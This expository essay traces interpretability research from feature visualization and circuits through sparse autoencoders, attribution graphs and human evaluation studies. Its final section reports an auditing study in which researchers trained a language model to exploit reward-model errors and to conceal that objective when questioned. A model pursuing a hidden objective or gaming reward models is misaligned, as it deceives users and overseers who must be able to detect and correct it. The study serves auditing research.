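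Searching an archive for the scans that most activate the neuron would reveal its response to bright corners only if the archive contained a scan with one. The search could also mislead the inspector if every scan with a bright corner also showed a diseased lung. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert preferred optimization because it separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause.

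### Why the image needs constraints

On a real network, the simple procedure mostly produces noise, filling the picture with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but don't occur in photographs. The researchers did not fully understand why, but thought that pooling and similar steps were an important cause, because they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

A neuron with two neighbouring pixels, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes 3a + b. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually almost equal, so in practice the neuron measures brightness. A program might maximise

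3a + b − ½(a² + b²)

where the last term stops the pixel values from growing without limit. The answer is a = 3 and b = 1. If the same weights repeated across the image, the result would be fine stripes, although nobody would describe the neuron as a stripe detector.

Researchers therefore add a regularizer, a penalty or procedure that favours more natural images. Subtracting (a − b)² from the formula penalises differences between neighbours and changes the answer to a = 2.2 and b = 1.8, so the stripes almost disappear. But they would fade in the same way if the neuron did detect stripes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledged that such penalties suppress real edges along with the noise.

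Another approach is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Researchers can also train a second model on real photographs and keep the image close to those to which that model assigns high probability. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

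The research project Explainable Intelligent Systems objects that researchers have repeatedly adjusted the method to make its pictures intelligible to people, a concern that resembles Herman's worry about persuasive explanations. A partial defence is that anyone can feed the finished picture to the network and confirm that the neuron responds. However, this check doesn't show that the neuron responds to similar things in ordinary photographs. Later experiments tested how far people can rely on such pictures.

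A single picture can also show too little of what a neuron detects. From one picture, a neuron appeared to detect the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. The researchers then generated several pictures for that neuron at once, penalising similarity between them, and some had no eyes. They concluded that the neuron mostly detected fur. Photographs that activated the neuron, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur, broadly confirmed this.

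### Attribution to neurons instead of pixels

The researchers who later developed circuit analysis did not start by rejecting attribution. The *Distill* article that Google's post announced, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), combined it with feature visualization. It pairs each neuron's activation with a picture of what activates the neuron, and then estimates how much the neuron contributed to a label's score:

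contribution = activation × gradient of the score with respect to that activation

For the two-pixel network at (3, 1), this gives 4 × 2 = 8 for the sum neuron and 2 × (−1) = −2 for the difference neuron. The formula is gradient times input, applied to neurons inside the network. Unlike the pixel scores of (3, 3), these results show that one neuron raised the score and the other lowered it. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a user could see that a detector for floppy ears had contributed to the label, rather than seeing only a bright patch on the side of the dog's head.

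*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* criticises ordinary saliency maps for two reasons. First, a single pixel means little apart from its neighbours and changes with the picture's brightness or contrast, so it may not be a sensible unit of explanation. Second, a typical map covers only one label at a time and leaves out the hidden layers. The article also doubts attribution methods in general, saying there is "reason to think that all our present answers aren't quite right". It used a simple attribution method in the expectation that a better one would replace it. The article appeared in March 2018, seven months before the paper on randomization tests.

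Naming every neuron is impractical because the network in the article has hundreds of channels in a layer, and tens of thousands of neurons if each position is counted separately. The article therefore uses matrix factorization, a standard way to approximate a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns, to sort neurons that fire together into a small number of groups. This grouping loses information. Each image also needs its own groups, so a safety researcher would still have to work through the scans one at a time.

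Google and OpenAI developed activation atlases to try to show more of a network at once, and Carter (2019) announced them for Google. According to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), the researchers ran a million photographs through a network and recorded the activations of one layer at one random position in each. A program arranged these lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar lists close together, and divided the map into a grid. It then averaged the activations in each cell and generated a picture from the average. The researchers used attribution to estimate which answer each cell supported most, and labeled the cell with that answer.

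The atlas for a middle layer has regions for animal heads, fur, water, text and people. It also helps explain particular answers. The network seems to recognise a fireboat from windows, a crane and water, but the windows alone count even more towards "streetcar". The researchers used an atlas to predict that adding a baseball to a picture could change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

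An atlas can only contain activations that occurred in the sample, as the article says. If none of the million scans in a hospital's sample had a bright corner, no cell of the atlas would show the corner neuron active. An atlas also shows only which neurons are active together, not how one layer computes those activations from the layer before.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned to the weights. They were six researchers at OpenAI, and they had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in the image classifier InceptionV1. Most interpretability research tried to give a simple explanation of a whole network. They proposed to start with neurons and single weights, as biologists with microscopes had started with cells, and made three claims:

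- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can understand them.
- Weights connect features to form circuits, which people can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

A feature here is something the network detects, such as a curve or a floppy ear. In feature attribution, the word means a part of the input. A direction is a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer, for example 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another. A single neuron is often enough to represent a feature. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them.

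Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The claim about features was already controversial, because other researchers had argued that image classifiers rely mainly on texture and that seemingly meaningful neurons may be misleading.

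The third claim had the weakest support, which Olah and colleagues described as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and one other simple kind of feature in four well-known networks, and had seen a couple of simple features recur in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They had not compared whole circuits. Rohin Shah's main objection was the amount of work involved, which depends partly on whether this claim is true. If the same circuits keep appearing, ten person-years spent on one image classifier make the next one easier to understand. Otherwise researchers would have to start again with each network, and Olah and colleagues thought they might have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

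### Evidence that neurons detect curves

The best-supported example in *Zoom In* is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each in a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves, and four of them concern what activates the neurons:

- Images optimized to activate the neurons contain curves.
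- The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
- Artificial pictures of curves activate a neuron only near its orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly.
- As someone rotates a photograph, one neuron gradually becomes inactive and the next in the family takes over.

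The other three concern the weights. The connections from earlier neurons, which detect lines and simpler curves, form a sensible procedure for detecting a curve. Later neurons that receive the curve detectors' output respond to shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, when the researchers set the weights by hand, using only their understanding of the procedure, the resulting artificial neurons behaved much like the originals. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later published the full reconstruction in *Curve Circuits*.

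The arguments are stronger together because each has different weaknesses. Photographs of curves may have something else in common, a possibility the artificial pictures rule out. An optimized image shows only an extreme case, while the photographs also cover weaker responses. The handmade neurons are the most impressive evidence, since they don't depend on how a viewer interprets a picture. They also meet Daniel Filan's standard on a small scale, because people can read the reconstruction and substitute it for the original.

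Olah and colleagues still could not rule out rare cases in which something other than a curve activates the neurons, and they did not know what many of the smaller weights were for. These gaps are minor for most purposes, but they matter more to safety researchers, who are trying to find rules that take effect only in rare cases.

Curves are also an easy case, since most people would expect an image classifier to detect them. *Zoom In* therefore includes a feature that nobody on the team had expected, a detector for places with fine detail on one side and little detail on the other. Such contrasts often occur where an object stands in front of a blurred background, so they help the network find the object's boundary. This is some evidence that the researchers weren't finding only what they already had in mind.

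### Reading a car detector from its weights

A neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Its strongest inputs come from neurons that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. Because the network is convolutional, each of these connections is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The window weights are positive in the upper part of the grid, and the wheel weights are positive in the lower part.

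A simplified version divides the area into an upper and a lower half and uses invented numbers:

| Earlier feature | Weight in upper half | Weight in lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Window | +2 | −1 |
| Car body | +1 | +1 |
| Wheel | −1 | +2 |

The bias is −3. To read the circuit, an inspector first works out what the three earlier neurons detect, then describes the weights in those terms. This neuron responds to windows above wheels, with a car body around them. An ordinary car gives 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 − 3 = 3, so the neuron is active. An upside-down car gives −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 3 = −3, which ReLU turns to zero. The upper windows of a house give 2 − 3 = −1, so they don't activate the neuron either.

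The inspector has worked out all of this without a photograph of an upside-down car. A saliency map of an ordinary car might highlight the windows and wheels, but it would not show that their arrangement matters. The inspector can also use the description to predict the effect of changing the network. If someone swaps the two weights for wheels, the sum for an ordinary car falls to 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 3 = 0, and the neuron responds to a car with wheels on its roof. Olah and colleagues emphasised that such predictions make claims about circuits falsifiable.

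A description like this has to change when the weights change, because it describes them, but a guided-backpropagation map can stay the same. In the two-pixel network, the map did not change when an output weight went from −1 to −5, which someone reading the circuit would see immediately. Replacing all the weights of a large classifier with random numbers would still leave the outline of the car in the map, but someone inspecting the weights would no longer find a rule about windows above wheels.

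This is an advantage, but an explanation that depends on the weights can still be wrong, because the names given to neurons may be misleading. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) compares a neuron's picture to the name of a variable in a computer program, and the weights to the program's code. A good name helps, but the code determines what the program does. If the "wheel" neuron also responds to dinner plates, the arithmetic in the example is still correct, but the inspector will be surprised when a plate below a window counts towards "car". To trust the name, she has to trace the wheel neuron back to its inputs, then trace those inputs back in the same way, towards the pixels.

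The published interpretations also simplified the network. Many of the weights in *Zoom In* combine two successive steps and ignore a ReLU between them, and the descriptions leave out many small connections. In a longer circuit, which spans four layers and detects dogs' heads, the researchers found separate pathways for heads facing left and right. The pathways inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. The article announced a plan to test this account by editing the weights but did not carry it out.

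### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The method works best when each neuron has one meaning, but many neurons have several. The 2017 article on feature visualization showed a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. *Zoom In* later used it as the main example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. The optimized pictures contain cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny fronts of cars, so the neuron does not seem to detect a subtle property that cats and cars share.

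Neurons with several meanings make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships between meanings.

The car detector suggested why these neurons exist. One layer has a neuron devoted to cars, but the next layer spreads the information about cars over several neurons, most of which mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and thought it allowed a network to represent more features than it has neurons.

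Suppose a layer has only four neurons, and each feature activates two of them. There are six pairs, so the layer can represent six features. A car activates neurons 1 and 2, a dog activates 2 and 3, and a boat activates 3 and 4. A later neuron can detect dogs by computing

ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 3 − 1)

The dog detector's result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for a dog and 0 for a car or a boat alone. Neuron 2 is polysemantic, because it responds to both cars and dogs, but the network can still distinguish them. But if a photograph shows a car on a boat, all four neurons are active, and the detector's result is 1 although there is no dog.

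Superposition therefore works well as long as the wrong features rarely occur together, and causes errors when they do. In his 2023 talk, Olah said that without an understanding of superposition, unknown behaviour could always appear suddenly. He thought much of mechanistic interpretability's usefulness for safety would depend on solving the problem. In 2020 the team could only suggest remedies, such as "unfolding" a network into a larger one in which every neuron has one meaning.

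### The name "mechanistic interpretability"

*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles in *Distill* that ran until April 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first public use of "mechanistic interpretability" to this series, but the idea goes back to at least 2018. According to a note at the end of *Zoom In*, Olah began trying to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights" that year. Filan wrote about mechanistic transparency the same year.

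In 2024 social media posts reproduced by Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah explained why he had wanted to distinguish his work from the saliency maps of around 2018. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain were deeply sceptical of such methods. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit", a view Olah attributed to the colleague's experience of saliency maps. He hoped that a new name would persuade such sceptics to reconsider his work. He also said he wanted to understand how a network's weights correspond to algorithms.

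These recollections date from about six years later, but they fit the earlier evidence fairly well. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* criticised saliency maps in 2018, and most of the researchers who ran the randomization tests that year worked at Google Brain. In his 2023 talk, Olah told a similar story about a colleague but presented the remark as a judgement on interpretability research in general. He offered to discuss it with anyone in the audience who agreed with it.

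*Zoom In* also judged success differently from explainable AI. Some researchers wanted a benchmark that would rank interpretability methods, and others wanted to test explanations on users, as DARPA had. Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making specific claims that experiments could refute. Under this standard, an explanation did not have to help a doctor or a loan applicant. One reader, in a forum post also titled *Zoom In*, welcomed the article's claims as concrete and testable enough to build a field on.

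### Language models and a second community

Olah began this work at Google and continued it at OpenAI, then left with Dario Amodei and others to found the AI company Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that they made interpretability central to the company and applied it to language models, which predict the next word of a text. In 2021 they worked out some of the basic mathematics for this. They found a few neurons with clear meanings, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of words and concepts, so superposition was a much bigger obstacle than in image classifiers.

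The team's first report on language models, published in 2021, contained the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. It compared the work to that of a programmer reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. One early result was the induction head, a mechanism that continues repeated patterns. Given the text ABABA, it finds an earlier A that was followed by B, and so predicts B.

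A separate community was already working on interpreting language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to 2016, when researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began publishing detailed studies of how networks represent grammar. It held its first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the field's main conference gave interpretability its own track in 2020. These researchers had studied individual neurons, altered them to see what changed, and trained small classifiers called probes to read information such as parts of speech from a network's activations.

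The newcomers mostly published in different places. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic research appeared on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or circulated in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the AI safety community argued against publishing at all, fearing that the results would help others build more dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers did not know that this community was growing, and mechanistic researchers may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

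One result was confusion over who had invented what. Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another to see which of them affect the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. In his 2022 guide to the field, Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic but the 2022 paper as not mechanistic, although it relied on the technique. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct", and pointed to its culture and research taste.

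### Why the field split

The simplest explanation is that safety researchers were asking a different question, which needed different methods. Reading the car detector's weights helps them find rules that no test has triggered, which a saliency map of a car does not. This explanation fits the early work on image classifiers well. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new in computer vision, where saliency maps dominated interpretability research, and that computer vision dominated machine learning. At one of the main machine learning conferences in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the leading vision conference as cited any of the leading NLP conferences.

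The two groups' different research questions do not explain their separation after 2021. In language research, the mechanistic newcomers' goals and methods continued those of the existing field, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Some mechanistic researchers also went back to gradient-based attribution to estimate quickly which parts of a network matter for an output. If the research question alone had determined each group's methods, the boundary should have disappeared once both groups were studying the same models with similar tools.

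Saliency maps had also lost credibility, and judging by Olah's own statements, this best explains the name. It explains the research itself less well. Olah and his colleagues were still using attribution in the 2019 atlases, after the randomization results had appeared, and those results did not require anyone to study weights. A researcher who only wanted a more reliable saliency map could have used the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, which had both passed the randomization tests.

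Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the split mainly in social terms. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they believed that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding models might reduce the danger. They had their own forums, training programmes and funders. By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people used "mechanistic" to describe research on causal mechanisms, any study of a model's internals, whatever this community produced, and even interpretability research as a whole. NLP researchers had started to adopt the word too, partly because it attracted students and grants. This explanation fits the period after 2021 better than the others. However, the social division was not arbitrary, because concern about safety had brought the newcomers together.

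Some critics from explainable AI suspect that the label protected similar work from known objections. A sceptic who accepted that circuits had nothing to do with saliency maps might not ask whether they had the same weaknesses. The history of probes shows that this risk was real. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that many probing methods, without proper controls, seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similar problem with saliency maps, and anyone who ignored the earlier literature was likely to have to rediscover it. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many criticisms of probes also apply to later mechanistic methods.

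There is less evidence that the label was meant to avoid criticism. Olah has said openly that he wanted sceptics to reconsider, and *Zoom In* called its claims speculative, described polysemantic neurons as a major challenge and proposed ways to disprove its explanations. But the new name led people to look at the work afresh before most of those explanations had been independently tested, and the examples in *Zoom In* were chosen as illustrations.

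## Mechanistic interpretability put to the same kinds of test, 2021 to 2026

*Zoom In* interpreted neurons after thousands of hours of work on one network. It was unclear whether its pictures would tell people without that experience much about those neurons. A group in Tübingen ran an experiment to find out.

### Synthetic pictures against photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two photographs and asked which one activated a particular channel of InceptionV1 more strongly. To make the choice as easy as possible, the researchers paired a photograph that activated the channel very strongly with one that activated it very weakly. Participants could also study reference images for the channel, which were either synthetic pictures generated with the method of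 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert or other photographs with extreme activations.

The ten participants in the first experiment answered 82% of questions correctly with synthetic images as references and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With no references, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results, and experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, their scores fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

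The pictures therefore contain information about what a channel responds to, but the photographs, which the researchers included as a simple baseline, contain more. Borowski and colleagues also checked whether the channels researchers like to publish are unusually clear. Participants did slightly better on hand-picked channels than on random ones, but the difference was not significant. With ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

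The task favours photographs in one respect, because the reference and test photographs came from the same collection. The experiment therefore did not measure the advantage safety researchers care about most, which is that a generated picture can reveal what activates a neuron even if no photograph in the collection does. The result is still evidence against using generated pictures as a general guide to how a network handles ordinary images.

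### Larger networks and harder questions

Chris Olah had predicted that networks would become easier to interpret as they grew stronger, at least until they surpassed people. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to compare nine image classifiers. These ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a model with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, most of them single channels.

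Participants scored about 80% with photographs, whichever network was tested. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, and participants scored lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. With synthetic pictures, scores may have fallen as the networks became more accurate. A network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input was easier to understand from synthetic pictures than the ordinary version, but photographs were still far more helpful.

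The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. They kept the same reference images but drew the strongly activating test photograph from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic pictures. The researchers found no sign that a unit's extreme responses formed a separate group, which might have made the harder test unfair. People who seemed to understand a unit had mostly learned to recognise its most extreme cases. This result shows why Olah's team had to examine the curve detectors' weaker responses as well.

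The evidence against Olah's prediction is fairly strong but has gaps. He had compared GoogLeNet with the older and weaker AlexNet, which was not among the nine networks, so the study tests only whether the improvement continued after GoogLeNet. It apparently did not. Zimmermann and colleagues also assumed that each feature belongs to a single unit, so their experiment would miss any clearer concepts that a larger network spreads over several neurons, as in superposition.

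The researchers also estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. That is 500 times what Rohin Shah thought it cost to train an image classifier, and it would pay only for measuring how well people understand each unit separately.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to solve the problem of neurons with several meanings. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features at a time, much like the "unfolding" that *Zoom In* had suggested. Given a list of activations x, it computes

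z = ReLU(W_enc × x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec × z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The list z is typically 16 to 64 times as long as x, and each entry, called a latent, stands for one possible feature. Each latent has its own direction in the decoder, which is the pattern of activations it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × Σ z

so the reconstruction has to be close to the original, while the penalty λ keeps most latents at zero. Some newer versions instead fix the number of latents that can be active. To interpret a latent, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and usually ask a language model to describe what they have in common.

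In the four-neuron layer from the discussion of superposition, a car activates neurons 1 and 2, a dog activates 2 and 3, and a boat activates 3 and 4. An ideal SAE would have a latent for each of the six pairs of neurons, and would describe the activations (0, 1, 1, 0) as one dog. But a car on a boat gives (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does a dog together with whatever activates neurons 1 and 4. Both descriptions use two latents and reproduce the activations exactly, so an accurate and sparse reconstruction may not be the right one.

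Researchers first demonstrated sparse autoencoders on small language models in 2023, finding latents for DNA sequences and legal language, and soon applied them to models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Many of the latents looked convincing, but so had saliency maps, some of which turned out to change little when researchers randomized the network's weights.

### Autoencoders on random networks

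The closest parallel to the 2018 randomization tests came in January 2025 with *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number of similar size. In another, they kept the learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment. A third version was the model as it was before training.

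For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model write a description of each. They then gave the model texts with certain words marked, and it used the description to judge whether the marked words activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control version, which received fresh random numbers in place of each word, scored close to chance. Standard measures of reconstruction also separated the random networks from the control more clearly than from the trained network. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, so the problem depends on model size.

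A random network can score well because many latents respond to a single word. If "whale" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, random weights will turn it into a recognisable pattern. An SAE can then learn a latent for "whale", and a language model will describe that latent correctly even though the network has learned nothing about whales. The control removes this regularity by changing the numbers for "whale" every time the word appears.

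Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation is spread over different words. A latent that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained network, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas, but stayed low in the random networks. The SAEs had therefore found different things in the two kinds of network, a difference the usual scores did not show.

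This makes the result less damaging than the one for guided backpropagation, whose maps themselves barely changed. Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but later retitled it to place the fault with the metrics. They say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones. Earlier studies support this. Scores had distinguished trained from random one-layer models, and SAEs had extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful ideas in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, whereas most words are.

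One could also argue that the SAEs described the random networks correctly. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few features, x = D × z, where most of z is zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives W × x = (W × D) × z, which is still a sum of the same few features in new directions. A random layer can therefore pass on structure that was already in the text. Small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may also make their inputs look sparser, but the experiments did not settle which of these two effects matters more. Either way, a good average score on a trained model is weak evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned.

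### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. If learning those parts matters, an SAE that cannot learn them should do much worse.

They tried three restrictions. In the first, every latent's decoder direction was random and fixed, so the SAE could learn only when to use it. In the second, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, which largely determined when each latent was active. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions started at random and could move only a limited distance. The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's smaller language models. The table gives the main comparison.

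| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Match between single latents and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precision when editing the model's facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These differences are small for a comparison between learned and partly random explanations. But the soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Gemma's activations at this layer have 2,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature. A direction that combines 0.8 of its starting point with 0.6 of the feature is allowed, and its similarity with the feature is about 0.6. The SAE can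 therefore learn a great deal within this limit. The versions with a completely fixed encoder or decoder are cleaner controls, though the other half of each still learns from a trained model.

The researchers also built artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each example was a 100-dimensional sum of about 20 features drawn from a set of 3,200. When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features, with one finding only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each example, found 99.9%. TopK's result shows that the features could be recovered, and the other three results show that good reconstruction does not guarantee finding the right features.

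In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one example in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Using a latent for a feature that rarely appears does little to reduce an SAE's reconstruction error. This is a serious weakness for safety, since a model's dangerous rules may depend on rare features. Real models may be less crowded than this artificial one, but nobody can check directly because their true features are unknown.

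The latents an SAE learns also depend heavily on its own random starting point. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained large SAEs on the same model and data from different starting points, and only about 30% of the latents in one had a counterpart in another. A list of latents may still be useful, but it is not a unique inventory of what the model represents.

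### Probes and a change of agenda

Even if SAEs find real features, a simpler method may work just as well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released a large public collection of SAEs in 2024, reported such a case in March 2025. Korznikov and colleagues cite this report among the negative results that prompted their study.

The DeepMind researchers wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. They compared SAE latents with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe did better and took much less compute. Training SAEs on conversations closed about half the performance gap. The team said it would give basic SAE research lower priority but keep SAEs as one tool among others, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

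The test favoured probes because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. An auditor searching for an unknown flaw has no such examples and doesn't know what to look for, just as users in the planted-fault trials on image classifiers did not know which cue to suspect. The DeepMind team did find SAEs useful for noticing misleading patterns in its data. But monitoring for known kinds of harm is one of the main practical uses proposed for SAEs, and here they performed worse than probes, which NLP researchers had used for years.

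In December 2025 the team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where Neel Nanda and his colleagues wrote that they had moved away from trying to fully reverse engineer networks. They would instead start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task to stand in for it, and use whatever method worked best, even if it did not involve looking inside the model. Testing on a measurable task gives researchers a clear way to discover that they are wrong, but a method can do well on the task and still fail on a deceptive model that nobody has been able to test.

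Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that complete understanding was still worth pursuing because it should help with unforeseen failures, and that researchers were making progress towards it. One of his examples was OpenAI's work on language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. The circuits these models use for simple tasks are small enough for people to read, which revives Daniel Filan's hope of training networks to be understandable. But the models need far more computation than ordinary ones of the same ability, so for now they are used only for research. Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research orientations in the field.

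### Attribution inside the network

While some researchers questioned SAEs, others combined similar methods with gradient-based attribution. The simplest version, attribution patching, is a shortcut for activation patching, the technique of copying activations between runs. Testing a million neurons one at a time that way takes a million runs. In 2023 Nanda described a way to estimate all the effects at once:

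estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) × gradient

The gradient is of the output with respect to the activation. Computing the formula takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. It is closely related to gradient times input, but it uses a second run of the network instead of a blank baseline.

In the two-pixel network, f = 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the input (3, 1) gives 6 and the input (1, 3) gives 8. The sum neuron's activation is 4 in both runs, so its estimated effect is 0. The difference neuron's activation falls from 2 to 0 and its gradient is −1, so its estimated effect is (0 − 2) × (−1) = 2, which is the whole difference between the outputs. Applying the same formula to the pixels gives −2 for x1 and 6 for x2, which add up to 4 instead of 2. The neuron scores also identify the neuron that compares the two pixels, a comparison the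 pixel scores don't show.

Attribution patching has the same saturation problem as gradient-based saliency maps, so it can miss an activation that matters but has a gradient of zero. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, found that the method overlooked important parts of language models partly for this reason, and proposed corrections. Running the actual patch on the highest-ranked parts catches false positives but does not find important parts that the method ranked too low.

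In March 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs, which trace a language model's answer through many internal features. The researchers trained a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but imitates part of the model's computation using sparse features. For a single prompt, they then held fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and added correction terms so that the imitation matched the model's output exactly. The effect of one feature on the next is then the product of its activation and the weights between them. A graph of the strongest effects shows a possible route from the prompt to the answer.

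When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which led to "Austin". The researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features in the original model with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This result is much better evidence than the graph alone because it shows that the intermediate step affects the model's answer.

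*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the features in such a graph as abstractions of the model's internal properties. Because these features are not parts of the input, they can represent "Texas" even though the word does not appear in the prompt. A map of the prompt could highlight only words it contains, such as "Dallas" and "capital".

Internal attribution, however, needs more assumptions than attribution to pixels, because a second network has to learn the features and people or language models have to name them. A graph can therefore be wrong if its features are artifacts, if their names are misleading, or if the correction terms contain the important part of the computation. Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also explains only one answer to one prompt, so, like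 a saliency map, it may not apply to untested cases. To find more general explanations, researchers have to look for mechanisms that recur across many graphs or examine the weights directly.

### An audit for a planted objective

Anthropic also returned to the auditing game that Olah's team had devised for image classifiers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model an objective and asked four teams to discover it.

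Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that imitates people's judgements of good answers. The planted objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even if users would not want it. To instil it, the researchers had a language model generate many fake research reports, blog posts and memos describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors. The model also began exploiting the other five, and new errors described in a prompt, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it to keep the objective secret when questioned.

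| Team | Access | How it found the key documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE latent | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Questioning the model, then an SAE latent | 31 |
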